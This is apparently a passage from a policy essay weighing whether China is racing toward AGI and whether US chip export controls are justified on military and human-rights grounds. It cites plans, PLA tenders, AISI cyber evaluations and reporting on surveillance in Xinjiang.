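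Translators render the clause differently. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) says China would "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". Euclera's *15th Five-Year Plan* has "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", though the Chinese original contains no word for "actively". Johanna Costigan, another participant in the DigiChina forum, prefers "general-purpose AI" because the Chinese word *tongyong* suggests wide use rather than a humanlike mind, and The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* makes the same point. This is weak evidence that the clause means something other than AGI, because *tongyong* AI is also the standard Chinese term for what Americans call AGI, and Xinhua translated it that way.

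The verb "explore" is better evidence. Costigan notes that AGI is missing from the government work report of the same month, which sets tasks for the year, and she infers that Beijing regards AGI as a longer-term goal. An online commentary, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, reads the clause as a declared aim but says that planners who give AGI half a sentence in 140 pages probably don't understand what it would mean. On Costigan's reading, the government has considered AGI and given it a modest place, while on the commentary's reading, it hasn't really considered AGI yet and could change its mind quickly. Neither reading describes a government that is racing in 2026, but the second would worry anyone who wants export controls as insurance.

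The planners do use urgent language elsewhere. In Euclera's translation, they promise "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI comes in the next section, alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. They want regions to expand computing capacity "moderately" and to make it cheaper for small companies. They promise only feasibility studies for very large AI clusters, the kind that a frontier model needs.

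One line in the plan's brain science entry goes further than "explore". Between research on brain diseases and the prevention of infectious disease, the planners commit to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". But the plan's own entry for AI breakthroughs covers chips, software, model design, interpretability and data security, and doesn't mention general intelligence, so it's hard to read the brain-science line as the centre of a national effort.

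Specialists disagree about how eager the plan sounds. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the plan's tone "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 best language models. Chorzempa finds military metaphors and a wish to win, much as in the American AI Action Plan. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, also expects planners to "bet big", with robots and humanoids among the main examples. These views are compatible if Beijing is eager to compete mainly in applications. The plan's chapter on AI Plus supports this reading by calling on the country to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". Competitive language alone is therefore poor evidence of a race to AGI.

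In April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of AGI and to its risks. When Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI two years later, the official summary stressed self-reliance and practical applications. Leaders can say different things in private, so these public statements show what Xi wanted officials and companies to prioritize rather than everything he believes.

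There is no public sign that this had changed by late 2026. In August the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2026) still described application as the core of AI Plus, and in October Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". These sources may not reflect a decision made quietly in the autumn, because a trade newspaper would be slow to report a policy change and an academic article would be slower still.

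### Local governments and state institutes

Chinese local governments race one another, mostly to adopt AI. In December 2025 the Chongqing Municipal Government's *Action Plan to Promote "AI+"* (2025) brought the national 70 per cent target forward a year, to 2026, and set a target of 80 per cent for 2027. The municipal government's next plan, the *AI Development Plan for 2026–2030* (2026), aims for more than 90 per cent by 2030 and for AI industries worth over 250 billion yuan. Chongqing wants to be known as a centre of AI application. Officials there advance by meeting Beijing's targets, so their plans are also a fair indication of what they think Beijing wants.

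The same incentives have scattered China's computing power. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that local governments had rushed to build data centres to meet targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them or the grid could supply them. Companies and agencies also tend to run their own small centres. She cites a state-backed estimate that about 28 per cent of China's computing is in the cloud, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States. In July 2025, Xi asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Scattered computing power is very poorly suited to a race to AGI, because developers need their chips in one place to train a frontier model.

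The Five-Year Plan aims to correct the waste with a national network that would pool computing power and send jobs to data centres with spare capacity. The network is meant to keep existing chips busy with many customers' work, but the government could later use the same scheduling system to reserve chips for one project. Transformer reports that the government has made no concerted move to centralize compute.

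Some Chinese cities and institutes are openly interested in AGI. Beijing's city government published measures to promote it in May 2023, nearly three years before the term appeared in a five-year plan. The city is also home to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that scaling up language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, think that AGI must be embodied, meaning that it has to learn by acting in the physical world. These institutes pursue AGI, but that alone doesn't show that China is racing toward it, and evidence is missing that the state gives them first claim on scarce money and chips.

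### Companies

Chinese companies talk about AGI much more freely than the government does. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said he hopes to create it. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective, and by September he was describing it as a stage toward superintelligence. The leaders of Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and Moonshot have stated similar aims. Such statements are easy to make and help attract researchers and investors, so they should count for less than what the companies do.

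Spending is the obvious way to check whether China is racing, and the largest American technology companies plan to spend far more than their Chinese counterparts. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years, and later said it would invest more. ByteDance planned to spend about $23 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report of December 2025. If Alibaba spreads its investment evenly, the two Chinese companies' total is about $41 billion a year, which is one-eighteenth of the American total, or about one-ninth per company. The Chinese plans are older, so the gap for 2026 may be smaller.

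The specialist developers have far less money. Zhipu raised around $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, as Transformer reports.

These figures show that Chinese developers can't match the American build-out, but they are much weaker evidence of what the companies want. Most of the $725 billion pays for data centres that also run search, advertising and cloud services, and a company with no interest in AGI would still need many of them to serve a billion users. When Alibaba or ByteDance rents chips in Southeast Asia, the cost is usually recorded as an operating expense rather than capital spending. Above all, Chinese companies can't spend money on chips that suppliers are barred from selling them. In a 2024 interview, Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

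The companies seem to want to stay near the frontier, judging by what they build. Caixin's figure of seven models out of 28 would be hard to explain if Chinese developers only cared about applying existing AI. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes them as "doggedly in pursuit" of American models and probably well placed to follow soon after if American companies reach superintelligence. This strategy, called fast following, means letting others make a breakthrough and then copying it quickly and cheaply, but it still requires training very capable models.

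Chinese AI companies are also responding to Beijing's incentives. Charles Sun of Yale, in the DigiChina forum, describes a proposed 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and energy subsidies that reportedly halve power costs for some data centres with Chinese AI chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips early because this had become a practical requirement for large public contracts. Sun thinks the state rarely tells companies which models to build. Instead, it makes some choices more profitable, and its incentives currently favour selling AI to businesses and public agencies.

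Secrecy is another possible sign of racing, but its absence doesn't rule racing out. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them, and Rendall and colleagues see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. This seems to favour the sceptics, since a company trying to win a race would be unlikely to share its work with competitors. But a company that is behind loses less by sharing, and free models win customers that it couldn't otherwise reach. Sun calls this a rational strategy when compute is scarce. Chorzempa adds that the Five-Year Plan leaves companies such as Alibaba free to keep future models closed. If the best Chinese developers stopped publishing once they caught up with the Americans, their earlier openness would look more like a tactic.

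### The two readings

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, gives the best-known version of the sceptical reading in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a 2026 book chapter. He argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). As an example, Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch.

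An interested party can still be right, so the sceptics' evidence about China matters more than their interests. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Transformer that Chinese leaders see AI as a tool and ask what it can do for their economic, political and social goals in five years' time. The country's top planning agency compared AI with the steam engine and electricity. *China's Next Technology Push*, from the transatlantic think tank GMF, draws much the same conclusion from the Five-Year Plan.

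Colin Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) is often cited on the same side, but Kahl, a former Pentagon official, makes a different claim. He thinks the United States and China are competing in several areas at once, such as frontier models, computing infrastructure, global sales and robots, and that each may lead in some of them instead of one country winning a single race. This doesn't rule out a Chinese effort to build AGI, and Kahl writes that Chinese companies are catching up at the frontier.

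William Hannas and colleagues at CSET disagree. They argue from Chinese-language research and policy that China is pursuing AGI, and that Americans miss it because they look for a Chinese copy of OpenAI. Their work published in 2025 describes Chinese scientists' doubts about language models and a programme in Wuhan to use embodied AI across industry and public life, where it would learn from real data. On this reading, using AI widely is one route to general intelligence rather than an alternative to pursuing it. The interest in embodiment at Zhu's institute and the brain-inspired system in the Five-Year Plan are both consistent with this view.

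This is a serious objection to any simple contrast between racing and applying. Hannas shows that parts of the Chinese state want AGI and have ideas about how to get it, but not that Beijing puts it first. The same evidence that supports the race argument's premise about China's aims also weakens its premise about compute. If China expects to reach AGI through robots, brain science and city-wide experiments, it may need fewer frontier chips than the argument assumes, in which case export controls would do less to stop it.

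Others simply assert a race. The historian Niall Ferguson describes a "barely controlled" race between the two superpowers in *AI and Global Security* (2026). That may accurately describe how the governments behave toward each other, but it isn't evidence about Beijing's interest in AGI. The question was already open in April 2025, when ChinaTalk published a debate called *Is China racing to AGI?*, and no document since has settled it.

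### What a shortage of chips hides

China's focus on smaller models, efficiency and applications doesn't show whether it wants to race toward AGI, because a country that can't train the largest models will concentrate on these either way. China Electronics News acknowledges that China has too little compute. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on scale with fewer chips and less capital, whereas adoption suits China's strong industry and plentiful industrial data.

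China's behaviour is weaker evidence about whether it wants to race if chips are scarce, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that China wants to race and that it mainly wants to apply AI. A government that mainly wants applications would behave as China does nine times out of ten. If chips were plentiful, a government that wanted to race would behave that way only one time in ten, so the observer should lower the chance that China wants to race from 50 per cent to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 10 per cent. If scarce chips meant that a government that wanted to race would behave that way six times out of ten, the same evidence would lower the chance only to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9), or 40 per cent.

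The best evidence on whether China is racing is behaviour that a chip shortage wouldn't produce. Beijing didn't need more chips to put AGI at the top of the Five-Year Plan, and could have done so if it had wanted everyone to work toward it. A shortage also gives a racing country a reason to concentrate its compute, because it has to pool its few chips to train anything large. China's scattered data centres are therefore stronger evidence against a race than they would be in a country with chips to spare. In 2025, Chinese regulators also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have taken every chip on offer, although one preparing for a longer contest might accept a delay to help its own chipmakers.

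China's preference for applying AI predates the first export controls of October 2022, so the controls can't have created it, though they may have reinforced it. Sheehan thinks AI Plus closely matches how Chinese leaders saw AI six years earlier. China's Internet Plus plan of 2015 had the same emphasis on spreading a technology through existing industries. But hardly any government was thinking about AGI in 2020, so this older preference doesn't show what Beijing would do if it came to believe that AGI was close and decisive.

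None of this rules out a secret programme. A government could leave AGI out of its public plans to avoid alarming Washington, and the data centre Harithas describes, hidden in an aluminium smelter, would show no outward sign. But a secret programme would need chips and top researchers from the same limited supply that China's companies use, and a large one would probably leave traces such as missing staff or unexplained chip purchases. The sources discussed here report no such traces, which makes a large secret programme less likely but is only weak evidence against a small one.

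### What the evidence supports

It is fairly clear that China's central government had not publicly made AGI its first priority by late 2026. The plans, the targets and the distribution of compute all fit a government that wants widespread use of AI and keeps AGI as a research option. The leadership's private priorities are probably the same, but this is much less certain because the evidence comes mostly from public texts and outside experts who read them. The chip shortage also makes the leaders' behaviour a weaker guide to their priorities.

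Several of China's best AI companies say they want AGI, train models close to the frontier and complain about the lack of chips. If they could buy many more chips, they would very probably use some to train larger models, whatever the State Council thought about AGI. It is harder to judge how many, since they would also need chips to serve paying customers. The H200 sales that Washington has permitted since January 2026 could provide a partial test, if outsiders can learn how Chinese buyers divide the chips between training and serving users.

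The race argument's fourth premise is therefore probably false in its strong form, that Beijing already puts AGI ahead of other uses of its resources, but probably true in its weak form, that some Chinese company would train the most capable model it could. A defender of the controls can still rely on the weak form, but then has to argue that the state would take over a company's AGI and use it to America's disadvantage, because Beijing's present plans don't establish this. Evidence for the strong form would most likely appear first in how China uses its compute. If the feasibility studies for very large clusters led to construction, and the government reserved the chips for a single developer, the view that Beijing isn't racing toward AGI would be much harder to defend.

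## Do the military reasons need a race?

The military reason for the controls doesn't depend on a race, because an army can use AI chips whether or not anyone is building AGI. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can guide a drone with a small image-recognition model or translate foreign messages with an ordinary chatbot. But the military reason holds only if the controls leave the PLA with worse AI than it would otherwise have, and that depends on what the PLA uses the chips for.

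### Weapons, simulations and general models

Weapons and sensors mostly use small AI models that do one job, such as spotting a ship in a satellite image. These models run on modest chips inside the drone or vehicle, where weight and power use matter more than peak speed. Developers can usually train them on a few servers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes PLA requests for software that tracks objects in sonar data and for a system that controls more than 80 aircraft at once.

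Older or Chinese chips are good enough for much of this. Landship, a Chinese company that fits AI into military vehicles, says its system uses Huawei chips to find targets in satellite images, according to a Reuters investigation in the Taipei Times (2025). In October 2022, observers told the South China Morning Post that the new controls would have little effect on Chinese arms production because the PLA used less advanced chips than civilian industry. These uses hardly depend on AGI either. Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure* quotes Probasco and her co-authors as writing elsewhere that the PLA is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs".

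Simulation, the oldest of the military uses, doesn't require AGI. Engineers calculate how air flows around a hypersonic missile or how a nuclear charge behaves, which replaces some real tests. The work can take anything from a few servers to a national supercomputer. It usually needs 64-bit numbers, but AI chips are built to work fastest with much shorter ones. The H100 is about 30 times slower at 64 bits than at 8. China can also do a lot of this work on its own hardware. Its Sunway TaihuLight, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2016, ran on Chinese-designed processors. The United States designed most of its nuclear weapons on computers far slower than a single modern AI chip, so extra compute improves the calculations but rarely determines whether a country can have the weapon.

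General models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can help with hacking, intelligence analysis and planning. An army can run one on a server or two, and Chinese chips can do that. Training a model near the frontier is harder. *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* (Smith and Burack, 2025) cites reports that DeepSeek delayed a model because of technical problems with training on Chinese chips. AGI would matter more for general models than for other military uses of AI, since a general model becomes more useful to an army as it becomes more capable. But the army would benefit from every improvement along the way, even if nobody ever reaches AGI.

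### Evidence that the PLA wants American chips

The PLA publishes many of its smaller tenders openly, partly to attract companies that have never worked for it. Probasco and her co-authors at CSET collected more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024. They selected the tenders using keyword searches and a language model, which also translated them, and then read a large subset by hand. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA is experimenting widely. The collection leaves out secret projects, and the researchers couldn't tell whether any of the systems worked or entered service.

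*PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, covers more than 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them name a chip model. The A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The records begin three years before the controls, so some of the A100 records may be of legal purchases. The H100 reached the market around the time the controls began, so practically all of its records must come from after the ban.

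WireScreen's title claims more than tenders can prove. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* points out that the records don't show whether controlled chips reached the military. Some of WireScreen's cases are contracts that a PLA institution had awarded, which are better evidence than requests, but they don't prove delivery.

Reuters used patents, which are better evidence of use because applicants describe hardware they have worked with. Over two years, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons", a group of Chinese universities with close defence ties, filed 35 applications that mentioned the A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters couldn't establish when the A100s had entered China, and a patent doesn't show that anyone built the product. Bloomberg News' *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs* reports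 that at least seven universities that support the armed forces have also looked for the newer H200s.

Nvidia disputes the importance of this. A spokesman told Reuters that small quantities of old chips don't "enable anything new" and that China "has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but the second claim isn't absurd, given how small many of the orders are. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but say they can't assess the scale of use from their documents. Many of the tenders also require Chinese technology. It is fairly clear that parts of the PLA want American chips and that some military researchers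 have used them, but how much the PLA would lose without them is unknown.

### Evidence that the PLA uses Chinese general models

The evidence on models is mostly about DeepSeek. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens over six months. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* reports that a senior State Department official cited more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek across the PLA and the defence industry, a figure Reuters couldn't verify.

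The tenders give a better idea of what the PLA wants from these models. McFaul and Bresnick describe one for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and another for use in propaganda and "psychological attack". A military unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks and defence, that could work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent penetration". Xi'an Technological University claims that its DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job it says would take human planners 48 hours. Nobody outside the university has confirmed this, and the speed of the assessments is not evidence of their quality.

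A tender that names DeepSeek doesn't show that the company helped, because anyone can download its models. The State Department official made the stronger claim that DeepSeek had willingly supported military and intelligence operations in ways that went "above and beyond" open access. The official spoke anonymously and offered no evidence that outsiders could check, so this remains an allegation. Whether it is true may not matter much for the export controls, because if the PLA can download the models, it benefits from the chips that trained them even if DeepSeek gives it no help.

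### Why Washington restricted the whole country

Before October 2022, the United States mostly tried to keep chips from military users and listed organisations while allowing sales to everyone else in China. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that the switch to China-wide controls was a very big turning point. Officials and analysts give three main reasons for the switch.

The first is military-civil fusion, a Chinese strategy to make civilian research and industry serve the armed forces. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) describes it as an effort to "eliminate barriers" between the two. If it works, there is little point in distinguishing civilian buyers from military ones. The Pentagon seems to agree. In June 2026 it added Alibaba, Baidu and the robot maker Unitree to its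 list of companies that aid China's military, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing's Military*. China's embassy accused the Pentagon of stretching the idea of national security too far.

The tenders suggest, however, that Beijing has only partly achieved its aim of fusion. If the army could take what it wanted from civilian companies, it wouldn't have to publish thousands of tenders. Many of them also exclude companies less than three years old, which keeps out some of the newcomers that fusion is supposed to bring in.

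A better argument is that chips are easy to pass on, which is true even if military-civil fusion works badly. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* says that American companies obeyed the old ban on military sales, but resellers inside China passed the chips on. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* reports that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners have won bids since 2022 to supply organisations blacklisted for military ties, though some of those deals may not have included Nvidia products.

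The Chinese military can sometimes use chips without moving them out of a civilian data centre. WireScreen found that the PLA's logistics force had awarded a contract worth about $2.8 million for computing time at Paratera, a commercial provider. An inspector who counted the chips would find none missing, so the count would not reveal the military use.

It can also be hard to say who counts as a military user. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, includes a tender from Peking University for medical AI equipment. The university has indirect ties to the defence industry, but the project may really be medical. Under an end-use control, an official in Washington would have to decide whether it counted as military.

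That official would have little information to work with. American inspectors can visit a Chinese buyer only if the Chinese government cooperates, and some of the suppliers in WireScreen's records are single-employee companies that exist to bid for one blacklisted customer. Ryan Fedasiuk, then at CSET, said one of the biggest problems for American regulators was knowing who supplies the Chinese military, and that they needed more analysts who read Chinese. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) adds that past smuggling to China rarely led to penalties.

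Lists of forbidden buyers also depend on politics. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (The Straits Times, June 2026) reported that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but that the government had held back to avoid angering Beijing. It hadn't added anyone since October 2025. Philip Luck of CSIS compared the list to "whack-a-mole", a game in which the player has to keep hitting.

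A country-wide rule avoids most of these judgements. Washington has since brought some of them back. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) noted that the H200 sales were to go to "approved customers", so someone must decide which customers to approve. Technology could make such screening easier. *Tracking AI Chips*, a CSET report from September 2026, assesses proposals for verifying where a chip is. But a chip's location doesn't reveal whose job it is running, so this would help more against smuggling than against a case like Paratera's.

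This explains why end-use controls work badly, but it doesn't mean a country-wide control works well. A laboratory that wants sixteen chips may still be able to buy them from a smuggler, even if the law also bans sales to every other buyer in China.

### What if the army is served first?

The most awkward objection to the military reason is that Beijing could supply its army first when chips are scarce. In an example with invented numbers, China has 100 units of compute without controls, its army needs 1, and the controls cut the total to 20. If the army gets its unit first, it loses nothing, and everyone else drops from 99 units to 19. The army would go short only if the controls removed more than 99 per cent of China's compute.

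| Case | China's total | What the army needs | Result if the army comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 100 | 1 | Army supplied; 99 left for others |
| Controls, small military need | 20 | 1 | Army supplied; 19 left for others |
| Controls, army needs a frontier model | 20 | 1 to run the model, after someone has used 30 to train it | Army has its unit, but nobody in China can train the model |
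| Controls, very large inference | 20 | 25 | Army is 5 short even if others get nothing |

The second row is probably close to the truth for weapons and most simulations. The largest contract in WireScreen's records, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 servers. Even with eight AI chips in every server, a generous assumption at that price, the cluster would hold 3,792 chips. Smith and Burack cite an American official's estimate that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and other estimates of close to a million. Even on the lowest estimate, the cluster would take less than 2 per cent of Huawei's output for the year. The PLA surely has other clusters, including secret ones, but it could have quite a few before Chinese production limited it.

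In practice the army doesn't always get chips first. WireScreen found failed tenders and shortages among suppliers, and Zhu Qichao, a PLA colonel who runs a research centre, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". PLA units seem to compete for chips much as other buyers do, at least in peacetime. The controls therefore delay the army and raise its costs now. But Beijing could requisition chips in a war, which is when American planners would most want the army to be short of them.

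The objection fails in the last two rows, very large inference and frontier models. Very large inference could become a military need if, for instance, the PLA wanted thousands of AI agents to monitor every satellite image and radio signal around the clock. Published tenders don't yet show demand on that scale, though they are a poor source of evidence on this question. The need for frontier models is easier to demonstrate, because the PLA is already asking for the best Chinese models it can get.

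McFaul and Bresnick argue for the controls on the grounds that, as far as they know, commercial companies rather than the government develop China's most capable models, and the PLA then adopts them. If a lack of compute slows the companies down, the PLA gets a weaker model, however many chips it has to run it on. The PLA's use of commercial models is also the best argument against end-use controls. When DeepSeek buys chips to train a model, there may be no military customer to screen out, because the PLA can download the finished model a year later.

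The same openness also limits what the controls can achieve. The PLA can download models from any country that publishes them, so it will always have access to the best open model in the world, whatever happens to Chinese developers.

### The cyber gap

Hacking is the clearest case where military value comes from general ability. In April 2026, two American general-purpose models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI's July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on such tasks. The two open models AISI tested, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, are both Chinese.

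AISI measured the gap by finding the older closed model that each open model matched. It gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of just under seven months. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed while the controls were in force.

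The estimate has several limits. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such tests. AISI didn't try hard to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly better than their results suggest. The results apply only to cyber tasks. A Chinese company or agency could also have a stronger model that it hasn't published. Most importantly, GLM-5.2 matched models from before the jumps of April 2026, and AISI doesn't claim that Chinese developers will repeat those jumps as quickly.

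A later test suggests that they hadn't done so by the summer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written by AISI and its American counterpart, covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. This is consistent with the estimate of 4 to 7 months, because K3 came out only three months after the April models, but it shows that a few months can make a large difference when progress is fast. K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can already break into a small, badly defended network once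 it has initial access.

The objection about priority applies here too, because these attacks cost so little. AISI estimates that one long run in the simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A thousand GLM-5.2 runs would cost $46,000, which is very little for an army. Chip controls can only delay a capable model, and can't make attacks like this scarce once it exists. Neither test shows how much of the present gap comes from a lack of chips, since Chinese developers also differ in experience, data and how much they copy from American models.

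A delay of a few months may still be worth having. AISI treats this delay as time for defenders to use the better models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. This benefit depends on Chinese companies training models near the frontier, which they already do, and on the controls slowing them down, not on whether Beijing wants AGI.

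## Do the human-rights reasons need a race?

The human-rights reason for the controls doesn't depend on a race, because a police force can use AI to watch people whether or not anyone is building AGI. The United States was already acting on this reason three years before the chip rules, when it began blacklisting Chinese surveillance companies. The reason contains two claims that are easy to confuse, which are that controls reduce repression and that the United States shouldn't supply tools for repression even if refusing makes no difference to the victims.

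### How human rights entered the controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lists the protection of human rights among the foreign policy aims that export controls may serve. In October 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live. Twenty were police bodies and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the face-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and the speech-recognition developer iFlytek. *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) linked them to "mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

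The listings applied to everything under US export law, so a supplier needed a licence to sell Hikvision a cheap camera chip as well as a powerful processor. BIS said it would presume denial for almost all of these goods. The later chip rules, by contrast, cover every buyer in China but only the most powerful chips.

In 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended human-rights review to nearly all licence applications. Until then it had applied the review mainly to police equipment, such as restraints and fingerprint analysers. Its *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* explains that controls are meant to "deter" abuses, which concerns what happens to the victims, and to "distance the United States" from them, which concerns what Americans do. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, had stressed the second aim when he announced the 2019 listings,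 promising to ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations", as Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* reports.

In December 2021, the United States launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative with Australia, Denmark and Norway. It produced a voluntary code of conduct in 2023, which about two dozen other governments endorsed. They agreed to consider human rights when they license exports of surveillance technology, but the code does not require them to refuse any particular product or buyer.

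The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the same reason for the first chip rules. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* quotes the October 2022 press release, in which BIS said the rules would restrict China's ability to "commit human rights abuses". A year later, BIS (2023) wrote of surveillance applications "that create national security concerns", which made human rights part of the security case. In 2024 it warned that advanced AI could help governments "monitor, track, and surveil citizens". Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) also lists human-rights violations among the risks in its background to the AI Diffusion Rule.

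After that, the human-rights reason appears less clearly, if at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mentioned neither human rights nor surveillance in the January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said the sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security 2026, press release). For the November 2026 rule on remote access, Holland & Knight quote a purpose that includes protecting "foreign policy interests". That could cover human rights, because the BIS document *Human Rights Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023) defines those interests to include them. But BIS had named surveillance openly for years, so such a general phrase is weak evidence that surveillance was still a motive.

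The safeguards have lasted better than the explanation for them. An exporter of H200s must certify that no organisation on the Entity List is a party to the sale or will get remote access to the chips. If the buyer rents out computing time, the exporter must also verify that listed organisations won't get remote access to algorithms trained on the chips. On paper, this excludes the Xinjiang police and the companies listed in 2019. The exporter must also rule out military users, which under American export law include national police. It is less clear whether a city's police count as military users, and an unlisted company that sells them software could still qualify to buy the chips. BIS can refuse such a sale under the 2020 policy, which the January rule didn't change, but that depends on officials asking about it.

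### American chips in Chinese surveillance

The best-known case is the Urumqi Cloud Computing Center in Xinjiang. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that the center had used Intel and Nvidia chips since it opened in 2016, and that the authorities used it to search surveillance footage for faces and patterns of behaviour. Both companies said they hadn't known of what they called misuse.

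The Associated Press (AP) published a much broader investigation in September 2025, based partly on leaked documents from a Chinese surveillance company. It found that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance system over two decades. IBM worked with a Chinese defence contractor on a national policing system, and Nvidia and Intel helped China's three biggest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras. Nvidia wrote on Chinese social media in 2022 that two Chinese companies used its chips to train patrol drones and systems that recognize people by how they walk. Nvidia told AP that these relationships had ended and that it doesn't work with the Chinese police.

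This is strong evidence that American technology helped build Chinese surveillance, but weaker evidence about the current controls, since much of the trade was legal and took place before 2022. AP also described databases, servers and police software, which are mostly outside the chip rules. In a second article, in October 2025, it reported that administrations of both parties had allowed such sales and had sometimes helped companies make them.

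One of the most damaging tools used in Xinjiang apparently needed little AI. In 2019, Human Rights Watch examined a police app connected to the region's central surveillance database. The system seemed to flag people by simple rules, such as whether someone was using a phone or car registered to another person. Collecting the data took an enormous police effort, but applying rules like these doesn't require an advanced chip.

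### Does surveillance AI keep people from protesting?

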